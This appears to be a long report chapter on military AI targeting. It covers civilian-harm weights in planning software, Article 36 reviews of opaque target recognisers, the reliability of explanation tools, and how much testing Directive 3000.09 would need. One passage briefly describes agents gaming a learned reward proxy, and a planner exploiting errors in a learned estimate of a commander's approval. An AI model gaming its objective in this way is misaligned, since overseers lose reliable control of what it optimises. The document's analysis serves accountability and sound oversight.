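The easiest way to include civilian harm in the objective is to multiply it by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from military value. Suppose option A has a military value of 8 and an expected civilian harm of 6, while option B has a value of 4 and a harm of 1. A then scores 8 − 6λ and B scores 4 − λ.

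| λ | Option A | Option B | Planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | A |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | B |

The choice changes at λ = 0.8. At λ = 1.5, A is worse than not attacking, which scores 0. Above λ = 4, B is also worse than not attacking.

No legal text gives a value for λ. The rule of proportionality forbids excessive civilian harm but doesn't specify how much harm a given military advantage can justify. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders choosing between two targets that offer a similar advantage to attack the one that would endanger civilians less. That doesn't settle this case, because A offers twice the advantage of B.

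The law also requires a judgement on each attack by itself, whereas the planner ranks attacks against each other. A and B might both be lawful, or both unlawful, whatever their ranking. And "excessive" may not mean a linear trade-off between military value and deaths. With a fixed λ, a large enough military value outweighs any number of deaths.

Errors in the estimates can matter as much as disagreement about λ. If A's true harm is 8 instead of 6, the choice changes at a λ of about 0.57. If it is 4, the choice changes at about 1.33. Two officers who agree on how much civilian lives should count could still choose differently because one has a better map of who lives near the target.

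### Limits instead of weights

One remedy is a hard constraint, like the filter on the X-62A. A commander could forbid any plan with an expected harm above 5, which would rule out plan A however valuable it is.

This avoids λ, but the limit of 5 is also a value judgement, like the thresholds in Lavender. Harm within the limit also doesn't count against an option. A planner with no other term for civilians would prefer an option with a value of 4.1 and a harm of 5 to option B, accepting four more units of harm for 0.1 more military value. And a fixed limit doesn't compare harm with advantage, as the law requires. A limit on the ratio of harm to value would make that comparison (A's ratio is 75% and B's is 25%), but somebody would have to choose the permitted ratio.

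Constraints work better for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, but the software still has to detect when a prohibition applies. A filter can reliably keep an aircraft above 1,000 feet because the aircraft can measure its altitude, but a ban on attacking schools wouldn't have protected the one in Minab, because the record didn't list it as a school.

### Letting people rank the options

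Another remedy is to leave the weighing to a person. The software can discard any option that another beats on both value and harm, which doesn't require setting λ. It would discard an option C with a value of 3 and a harm of 2, because B is better on both. The software would then show A and B with their values and harms side by side, and an officer would choose.

But comparing plans carefully takes time, and planning software is attractive mainly because it saves time. An officer with only about a minute per decision may take the first option on the list, as one Maven user seems to have done. The officer also sees only the plans the software generated. If all ten involve bombing and none involves waiting until the street is empty, ranking them won't reveal the better choice.

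Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggests keeping the software's tasks narrow so that officers still have a fairly good intuition of what the answer should look like and can check it (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This seems sensible for matching weapons to targets, where an experienced officer would notice if the software assigned an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, but it would help less with a plan for a thousand targets.

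### Learning the weight from commanders

Software could also estimate λ from commanders' past decisions. A commander who chose B over A behaved as if λ were above 0.8. With enough choices between different pairs, the estimate becomes quite precise.

But past decisions may have been bad. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told the magazine that a targeting model trained on historical information would be biased towards it. If commanders in an earlier war consistently underestimated how many people were in the houses they bombed, the software would infer that they gave civilian lives less weight than they intended, and would apply that weight in the next war. Commanders also disagree. If half of them act on a λ of 0.4 and half on 1.2, the average of 0.8 matches neither group.

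A learned objective is still a proxy. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents playing Atari games maximised a reward that another program had learned to predict. Eventually the predicted reward was high while the real reward was low. A planner that searches millions of options could similarly find the few for which the learned estimate of a commander's approval is badly wrong.

### Are human orders any clearer?

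Defenders of planning software can fairly reply that human orders are vague too. A commander who tells the staff to destroy the launchers and keep civilian casualties low hasn't specified λ either. One officer given that order might choose A and another B, and neither could say exactly what weight they had used.

Software of this kind still differs from an officer in two important ways. An officer can ask what an unclear order means, or notice that a case is unlike anything the commander had in mind, while the software calculates a score whether or not the case is unusual. The software also repeats its mistakes. If 20 officers each have a slightly different sense of what is excessive, some will be too permissive and others too cautious, but a planner with a λ that is too low will be too permissive in every plan it ranks.

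On the other hand, a written weight is easier to challenge than an officer's intuition. A lawyer who finds λ = 0.5 in the settings can work out that the planner selects A, ask who chose the number, and have it changed for every future plan. This is possible only if someone can find the number. When a language model ranks the targets, as Claude reportedly does in Maven, the trade-off between advantage and harm is spread across the model's parameters, so there may be no single number to find.

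## The Article 36 weapons review: judging a system whose reasoning cannot be read

Before using a new weapon, states that have joined Additional Protocol I must determine whether its use would break international law. A reviewer can study the design and test results of a shell or a mine. A target recogniser has test results too, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will attack.

### What Article 36 requires

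Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The words "in some" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon for one kind of use and forbid it for another.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the review covers every rule that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. The review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review and can't rely on the manufacturer's or another government's.

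More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews. Article 36 binds Ukraine and Britain but not the United States or Israel, the states behind Maven and Lavender. Those two review weapons as a matter of policy. The United States expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

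Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions may provide another legal basis for reviews. It obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state that fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully hasn't taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review, but considers the duty narrower than the one in Article 36 because it applies only before the weapon enters service and covers only the law of war.

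### Does it cover software that only proposes targets?

Buchan thinks decision-support software often counts as a means of warfare, which he defines as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. In his view, Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and the Gospel all qualify because they help people identify targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate doesn't qualify.

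The American approach is narrower. Buchan reports that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a US Army definition from 1979 limits a system to components that directly cause injury or damage. Maven Smart System would probably fall outside that definition. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that a review of a missile must consider a targeting sensor built into it. A state might therefore have to review a recogniser inside a missile but not the same recogniser on an analyst's laptop.

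Buchan's reading makes more sense for a system like Lavender, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name adds very little to what the software has already done. It also makes the Israeli military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" less important, because one test Buchan cites is whether a system collects and processes information for targeting, which a database can do. However, this test is so broad that it would cover MIDB, the American target database from the 1980s, if MIDB were new.

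In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Goussac and Liivoja recommend that reviewers ask whether international law regulates the function the software performs, rather than argue about categories.

### An imaginary munition under review

Suppose an army wants to buy a small munition that circles over an area for 20 minutes, searches for tanks with a camera and dives on the first one it detects. Nobody approves the target after launch, so this is an autonomous weapon system. In the vendor's tests, it detected 92% of 1,000 tanks and mistook 2% of 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks.

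The reviewer first asks how the army intends to use the munition. The army wants to attack tank units on open farmland in summer. Tanks are lawful targets and the warhead is an ordinary one, so no specific ban applies. If the munition used templates, the reviewer could read its definition of a tank, but this one's definition exists only in the network's weights. The reviewer can instead ask for the annotators' instructions and for counts of the training images by vehicle, season, terrain and viewing angle. Those records show what the network had a chance to learn and can reveal gaps, such as a training set with no tracked excavators.

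The reviewer can next use the test figures to estimate the system's expected effects without knowing anything about the network. In an area of farmland with 10 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, the system would make an average of 9.2 correct detections and 0.4 false ones, so about 4% of detections would be wrong. At the edge of a town with 10 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would make an average of 10 false detections, and about half of all detections would be wrong.

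Opacity makes it hard to know which vehicles are at risk. The vendor's 2% error rate means 20 errors among 1,000 civilian vehicles, and 16 of them might involve excavators. If the test included 40 excavators, the munition would attack 40% of them, compared with 0.4% of other civilian vehicles. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every error, with the vehicle type and conditions, instead of a single average.

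The reviewer then has to decide how far to trust the test evidence. The vendor's test images may come from the same flights as its training images, in which case a high score may partly reflect the ground. The army can run its own test in places that the vendor has never photographed, with nets, mud and decoys. It can also repeat Shaya's experiment of blanking out the vehicles. If the training images are in a closed archive like Ukraine's, the reviewer may have to submit code and accept counts in return. (The number of test images needed is a question for the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.)

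Finally, the reviewer can attach conditions to the weapon's use. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in those conditions.

The munition's software can enforce limits on altitude, viewing angle, date and location. Only people can enforce a limit on the number of civilian vehicles nearby, so somebody has to count them shortly before launch. The recogniser's opacity makes it difficult to determine the conditions in which it is safe to use. It might perform well on targets under light nets and on targets at dusk but badly on targets under nets at dusk, and the reviewer could not learn this from the design. The safest restriction is to permit use only in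 combinations of conditions that somebody has tested.

Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he suggests limiting the system to defensive use or stable environments, or keeping it under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

### Tools for looking inside

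The reviewer might also ask the vendor to show what the network relies on. Most tools for this produce a saliency map, a copy of the image in which the brightest areas are supposed to have influenced the output most.

Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories, describe the simplest version. For each pixel, a program calculates how much a tiny change in brightness would change the score:

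importance of pixel i = |∂s / ∂xᵢ|,

where s is the score for the class and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. If raising the brightness by 0.01 changes the score for "tank" by 0.002, the importance is 0.2. This measures only tiny changes. If the score has already levelled off near its maximum, a turret could have an importance close to zero even though hiding it would change the answer.

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the coarse grids produced by the network's later layers, which record where in the image certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the grid affects the class score, then adds the weighted grids to make a blurry heatmap.

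The Shapley values from the radar experiments divide a score among parts of the image. Suppose the score for "tank" is 0 with nothing visible, 6 with only the vehicle, 4 with only the ground and 8 with both. If the vehicle appears first, it adds 6 and the ground then adds 2. If the ground appears first, it adds 4 and the vehicle then adds 4. The Shapley values are the averages, 5 for the vehicle and 3 for the ground, which add up to the full score of 8.

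This method can uncover surprising behaviour. In one of the radar networks that Li and colleagues examined, showing the network the vehicle lowered the correct class's score, on average, for the four vehicle classes that were faintest relative to the ground. The network was still 95.7% accurate overall.

The most direct approach is to alter the input and see whether the answer changes. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues moved a small black square across MSTAR images in steps of five pixels and recorded how often the network was still right. For several of the armoured vehicles, accuracy fell most when the square hid the turret, and for the bulldozer, when it hid the cab and the blade. A second network, trained without randomly shifted copies of the images, seemed to rely more on the background for some classes. The two networks scored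 98.5% and 95.1%, a difference that would give a reviewer who saw only the scores little reason for concern.

### The network that was right 97.6% of the time

Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a neural network that classified MSTAR radar images with 97.6% accuracy. As Shaya reports, they found that the network relied on background clutter for six of the ten classes. Yet they also obtained 97.2% accuracy from images that showed only the vehicle, so the background added at most about 0.4 percentage points on the benchmark.

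This is a good reason for a weapons reviewer to examine more than the score. A munition with such a recogniser might pass a test on the original field but fail on another field for most of the classes it is supposed to recognise. A reviewer who had seen the heatmaps would at least know to order a test on different ground.

But *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), which applied Grad-CAM to the same dataset, reports that its network classified vehicles only from the vehicles themselves and that clutter played no role. The networks differed, so both results could be right, but zero is hard to believe when the lowest share Li and colleagues measured for clutter was 27%. A reviewer who received only the 2022 heatmaps would have approved the recogniser with more confidence than the evidence justified.

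Tests on altered images can also mislead. When Belloni and colleagues hid everything except the vehicle, accuracy fell from 98% to 34%, but Shaya's network reached 98.5% on vehicle-only images after training on them. The low figure is partly due to testing a network on vehicles against a black background when it had been trained only on whole images. Belloni and colleagues suggest filling the hidden areas with realistic clutter instead.

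In Belloni and colleagues' experiment, the network identified one vehicle, a ZIL truck, 97% of the time when only the clutter was visible. The network may have recognized the ground around the truck, but they suggest it may instead answer "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain. A reviewer could check this by hiding the other nine vehicles and counting how often the network still answers "ZIL".

### Explanations that look right and are wrong

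Some of the best evidence against saliency maps comes from an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained one set of networks with a faint watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so that the networks could use it as a shortcut. They trained a second set with the watermark on half of each, which made it useless as a clue, and a third set without it.

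The first networks learned the shortcut. The chance that they ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark stopped being informative. A useful explanation should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for these networks than for the others.

Five common methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether the picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they gave to that area, while what the network had learned about watermarks explained at most 3%. The maps closely resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter. An unfamiliar mark may really have disturbed the networks that had never seen one, but a map isn't much help to a reviewer if it doesn't show whether the mark disturbed the network or the network had learned to use it as a shortcut.

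This is a particular worry for radar, where the vehicle is usually the brightest thing in the picture, so a map that highlights it may be responding to its brightness. The objection applies less to Heiligers and Huizing's finding, because a preference for bright objects would have drawn the highlighting away from the grass. Clark and colleagues also didn't test Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM also can't show the cause of an error when that cause is absent from the picture, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates. A network had learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch in the training pictures, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep but couldn't highlight the missing patch. Tracing the answer back to the most influential training images did reveal the cause, but that requires access to the training images, which a vendor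 or a foreign ministry may refuse.

Different tools also disagree. Bauer and colleagues applied nine methods to six radar networks and measured whether the highlighted areas affected the score. One method produced trustworthy maps for only two of the networks, and another did so for all six. They recommend using several methods, though a vendor could then choose the one that gives the most reassuring picture.

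Even the test results for these tools depend on how the test hides parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, hid parts of breast scans, starting with those each method ranked most important, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. A lower score is better. When they painted the areas black, the best method scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for a random choice of areas. When they instead removed the areas from the network's calculations, the best method scored 0.336 and the random choice 0.512. The network was only 57% accurate, so the exact numbers may not carry over to weapons, but a reviewer should ask how a vendor hid the pixels in its tests.

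Some explanation methods do pass a controlled test. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained networks with a planted shortcut at 11 levels, from 0% to 100%. As the networks' accuracy on clean pictures fell, a good method should have given less importance to the real features. A new method's results followed accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two sets of photographs. An older method had a correlation of −0.84 on one set, so it tended to give the real features more importance as accuracy fell.

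A reviewer could ask for a similar test on the munition. The vendor would train one copy of the recogniser on images in which most tanks have a small artificial mark, and another on images in which the mark is equally common on tanks and trucks. If the explanation tool flags the mark only in the first copy, the reviewer has some reason to trust its maps of the real recogniser. If it flags the mark in both, the reviewer can ignore the maps.

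### Is measured performance enough?

Some lawyers doubt that a reviewer can approve a weapon without knowing why it works. Buchan warns that a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain it. Goussac and Liivoja write that without an explanation it may be difficult or even impossible to assess a system's reliability and foresee the consequences of using it.

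The opposing argument is that reviewers already accept weapons and people they can't fully explain. No one can predict which artillery shell will fall short, but armies fire enough of them on a range to measure the spread. Armies also train gunners, test them and let them shoot without being able to inspect their reasoning, and a gunner's own account of why he fired may be wrong. If a recogniser makes fewer mistakes than a gunner under the same conditions, it seems perverse to prefer the gunner because he can offer an explanation.

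This argument is convincing as long as the conditions are the same. The law doesn't require anyone to foresee each error, and a known error rate can be enough to judge whether an army can use a weapon lawfully.

The comparison with shells fails when conditions change. Engineers understand how wind, temperature and range affect a shell, so they can calculate its spread in conditions they never tested. No comparable theory predicts how a recogniser trained on farmland will perform in a town. The usual tests may not reveal that a recogniser relies on misleading cues, because test images often contain the same cues as the training images, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

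The comparison with people has a similar flaw. Someone who has learned to recognise tanks in a field can usually recognise them in a wood, and armies have long experience of the mistakes that tired or frightened soldiers make. A hundred munitions with the same weights also share every mistake, while mistakes vary from person to person.

Measured performance can be enough for a narrow use that a military can reproduce in tests, such as defending a ship against missiles on the open sea. It is much weaker evidence for a munition that searches farmland and villages. An explanation of the network's output wouldn't make up for this by itself, because the available tools are too unreliable to show that a network is safe, though they are more useful for finding faults. If a heatmap suggests that the recogniser relies on grass to identify targets, the military can test it on other ground and measure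 any drop in performance.

Buchan's own example points towards this middle position. His reviewer approves the driverless gun vehicle based on test results, and sets conditions that match those results, without ever learning how the software tells a civilian from a soldier.

### When an update needs a new review

A reviewer approves a particular set of weights, and the vendor may replace them a month later. Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, so states have to decide when an updated system counts as new and needs another review.

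Buchan would require another review only after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations. Software that protects a state's own networks would need another review if it gained the ability to attack the enemy's, but a drone would not need one if engineers made it lighter to save fuel. He rejects continuous review, although Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

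In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano propose a similar test, borrowed from expert guidance on cyber weapons. Significant changes call for a new review, but minor changes that don't affect how the weapon operates do not. They add that systems that learn need more care because learning can have unpredictable results.

Nobody can tell from the weights whether retraining made a minor change. Suppose an update to the munition cuts its errors on the 1,000 civilian vehicles from 20 to 15. The new version might still mistake five of 50 ambulances for tanks when the old one mistook none. Even correct new data can do this kind of damage, as in Shaya's experiment with an incomplete library.

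A practical rule would be to repeat the technical tests after every retraining, and the legal review only when certain triggers are met. The lawyer could set these in advance, such as any rise in errors on ambulances and buses, a new class of target or a new kind of terrain. Most updates would then need only a few hours of computer time. The army would have to refresh the test images regularly and withhold some of them from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the recogniser to the test.

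Learning in the field is harder to accommodate. If each munition's control unit adjusted its weights after every mission, the munitions could soon become different weapons, none of which anyone had reviewed. The simplest condition a review could set is to freeze the weights in the field, send the new images back and retrain centrally. This is slower, which is a serious disadvantage against an enemy who changes camouflage every few weeks.

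Vestner and Borgesano point to Germany, which combines legal reviews of cyber tools with operational planning, as a possible model for faster reviews. Buchan is more doubtful about reviews by commanders and their legal advisers in the field, because they may lack technical knowledge or access to experts.

A weapon can also change without any retraining. Lavender's weights could have stayed the same when the army lowered the system's threshold and began to act on its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Britain's policy, which Buchan quotes, is to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. Under that policy, both changes would have required a new review.

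### The UN talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in a UN group of governmental experts in Geneva. Goussac and Liivoja report that participants have consistently treated legal reviews as an important part of any future rules. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed good practices, and France has recommended that states exchange information about their procedures. The ICRC wants to go further, and since 2021 has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

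In July 2026, Goussac and Liivoja wrote that the main questions were still for states to settle together: which standards should govern military AI, how much human involvement the law should require and which uses it should forbid. They also noted that military AI has no agreed international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. In practice, this leaves each state to decide how predictable a weapon has to be and whether it needs an explanation as well as a test score.

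Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could build some trust by publishing how they conduct reviews, even if they keep the results secret. For instance, the army that bought the imaginary munition could announce that it repeats its tests after every retraining and never lets the weights change in the field. An enemy would learn very little from this about how to fool the recogniser.

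## US Directive 3000.09: how much testing would be enough

Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but the Pentagon has its own policy on how predictable a weapon must be, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected, but sets no number of tests and no acceptable error rate. Simple statistics suggest, roughly, that demonstrating a given error rate would take a large number of tests.

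### What the directive requires

The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Semi-autonomous systems attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. A drone that homes in on the tank its operator picked is therefore semi-autonomous, while the imaginary munition in the Article 36 review is autonomous because it dives on the first tank it detects.

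Developers must test both kinds of weapon in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request instructions from the operator. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" all this. The current version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave.

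Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a loophole, and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review.

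The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon system. The last exclusion probably covers Maven Smart System, and would cover an American version of Lavender, because both propose targets to people and don't fire weapons themselves. The same target-recognition software inside a missile would need the full set of tests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense at least for testing, because mislabelling a truck as a tank endangers the driver just as much when the software proposes targets to people as when it guides a missile.

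Decision-support systems are still subject to the Pentagon's 2021 "Responsible AI" guidelines, but these are weaker than the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey of officials who work on ten military AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. The GAO official who led the review pointed out that the guidelines come from a memo, not a department instruction.

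### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, although the Pentagon could have issued an update without releasing it.

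In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a quick rewrite of the directive could speed up fielding by compressing the tests (Gallego, 2026). Congress has meanwhile supplemented the directive with a provision on notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the version approved in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

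### How many trials show a low error rate

Suppose testers want to know how often a weapon attacks a civilian vehicle that it should leave alone. Each trial is one encounter with such a vehicle. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

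The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the error rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 trials with no errors, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one error occurs, showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 475 trials, and if two occur, it takes about 630.

Few published flight tests come close to these numbers. The safety filter on the X-62A passed all 14 of its test points in 2024. If the test points are treated as independent trials, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 19%.

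A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A programme that plans for exactly 300 trials is therefore likely to need more, unless the weapon's error rate is far below the permitted level.

Whether 1% is low enough depends, as with the imaginary munition, on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

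### Testing every combination of conditions

Those 300 trials are enough for only one set of conditions. Four types of terrain, three seasons, day and night, and three viewing angles make 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. At 300 trials each, showing an error rate under 1% in all of them would take 21,600 trials, or 432 days at 50 live trials a day. Showing a rate under 0.1% would take ten times as long, nearly 12 years.

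Even a weapon with an error rate of one in 10,000 in every combination would have an 88% chance of making at least one error in the programme's 21,600 trials. After an error, the testers would have to add trials in the combination where it occurred.

Testers could save money by spreading about 300 trials over all 72 combinations, with four in each, but they could miss a high error rate in a single combination. If they see no errors, they can say that the average error rate is under about 1%. But suppose the weapon makes mistakes 20% of the time in snowy woodland at night from directly above, and never in any other combination. The average error rate is then only 0.3%, and there is a 41% chance that the four trials in that combination show no errors. The problem might then first appear when a unit fights through a winter in the woods.

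Nobody has a reliable model of how conditions affect a recogniser's error rate. With one, engineers could run far fewer trials. They could reasonably argue that the combinations of conditions are related, so that good results in spring are some evidence of performance in summer, but the radar experiments and Maven's losses of accuracy in jungle and snow are reasons not to assume that results carry over.

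### Why 10,000 video frames may be worth 200

Video seems to offer a cheap way to get thousands of trials. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a recogniser that mistakes a tractor for a tank in one will probably do the same in the next. Statisticians measure this with a within-flight correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error in one frame tells us nothing about the other frames of the flight, and 1 if the recogniser gets all of them right or all of them wrong. For N frames in total, with m frames from each flight, the equivalent number of independent frames is

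N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If a test collects 100 frames from each of 100 flights, and frames from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198, independent frames. If the recogniser makes no errors, a tester who treats all 10,000 frames as independent would put the upper bound on its error rate at 0.03%. The correct bound is about 1.5%, which is 50 times as high.

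Adding more flights helps much more than recording longer videos, because a million frames from the same 100 flights would still provide only as much information as 200 independent frames.

| Flights | Frames per flight | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |

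A tester who sees no errors can't estimate the correlation from the test, because every flight has the same result. The cautious choice is then to count each flight as one trial, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3% for 100 flights. Even that bound may be too low if all the flights were over the same field in the same week. So when a vendor reports a test on 10,000 images, a buyer should ask how many flights, places and vehicles they came from.

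### An enemy who adapts

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble actual use, which an enemy has good reason to prevent. Suppose a recogniser misses 1% of uncovered tanks and 60% of tanks under nets. If one test tank in 100 has a net, the measured miss rate is about 1.6%. If the enemy then notices the weakness and covers every tank, the miss rate rises to 60%.

Testers can employ a "red team" to try to fool the recogniser, and report the error rate for each trick separately. This is probably the closest they can get to testing against the directive's adaptive adversary. But the results apply only to the tricks the team tried, and testers can't randomly sample tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet.

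The directive partly deals with this by requiring officials to verify, before fielding, that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But any change must go through further testing to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features, and a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires a new senior review.

### What retraining does to old results

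Three hundred trials without a failure are evidence only about the weights tested, and retraining changes the weights. An army that retrained its model every month and repeated the full test programme each time would need 259,200 trials a year.

Replaying recorded video is much cheaper. Engineers can run the new version on all the old recordings in a few hours and look only at the cases where its output has changed. This works for a recogniser, as long as the developers haven't trained it on those recordings. It works less well for an agent that flies an aircraft, because a different manoeuvre would have changed what the sensors recorded afterwards.

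Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. A version with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without an error. If a developer submits 20 such versions, each for 300 fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The officials who approve a weapon therefore need to know how many earlier versions failed.

### Failures that nobody anticipates

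A more basic objection is that no amount of testing can cover everything. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system performs as desired only if the data it collects is complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Such data is hard to collect in war because conditions are harsh and changeable and the enemy interferes, so some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

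The word "inevitable" is justified, because even a weapon with an error rate of 0.1% has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 encounters. Commanders can plan for these mistakes because they know roughly how many to expect. Holland Michel's argument matters more when conditions differ from those in the tests, because the measured error rate no longer applies and nobody knows the new one.

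Many failures can be anticipated in practice, so "impossible to anticipate" is too strong. Anyone who knew that Maven's training footage contained little snow could have predicted trouble in a Ukrainian winter. In a press release for the study (UNIDIR, 2021), Holland Michel also calls autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", but soldiers fail in unforeseeable ways too. Still, developers will always leave something out of the tests, so the practical question is how to limit the damage.

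The most dependable answer is to narrow the conditions of use. If an army permits a weapon only over farmland, in summer and by day, the 72 combinations fall to three, one for each viewing angle, and the 21,600 trials fall to 900. The directive already requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing. The restriction makes the weapon less useful, and there will be pressure to relax it if the fighting moves into woodland or continues into winter.

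Monitoring a system in service can catch some of what testing missed. Suppose a recogniser's error rate rises from 1% to 5% after the enemy changes its camouflage, and analysts check 100 detections a week. If they raise an alarm at four or more errors, they have a 74% chance of noticing the change in the first week, and about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a week when the error rate is still 1%. Such monitoring suits a decision-support system, where people can check detections before anyone acts on them. With a munition that destroys itself and its target, each error is a mistaken attack, and somebody has to examine the wreck to identify it.

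The directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding, but it is less clear how much monitoring takes place across military AI as a whole. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

### Can a recogniser refuse unfamiliar inputs?

A recogniser could also give no answer when an image looks unlike its training data. The simplest method is to withhold the answer whenever the confidence score is low. This can fail badly if the program is as overconfident as the one in the Air Force's 2021 test, where withholding answers with scores below 80% would probably have let most of the wrong ones through.

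Having software refuse to classify an image is more promising when the refusal depends on something the sensor can measure. In Shaya's radar experiments, networks trained at a single depression angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle, but accuracy averaged 57% at 15 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees. Software that refused every image from an untrained angle would have avoided those errors, but it would also have refused the images that the network classified correctly. The same rule would not have helped on new ground, where accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%, because the radar cannot measure how unusual a village looks.

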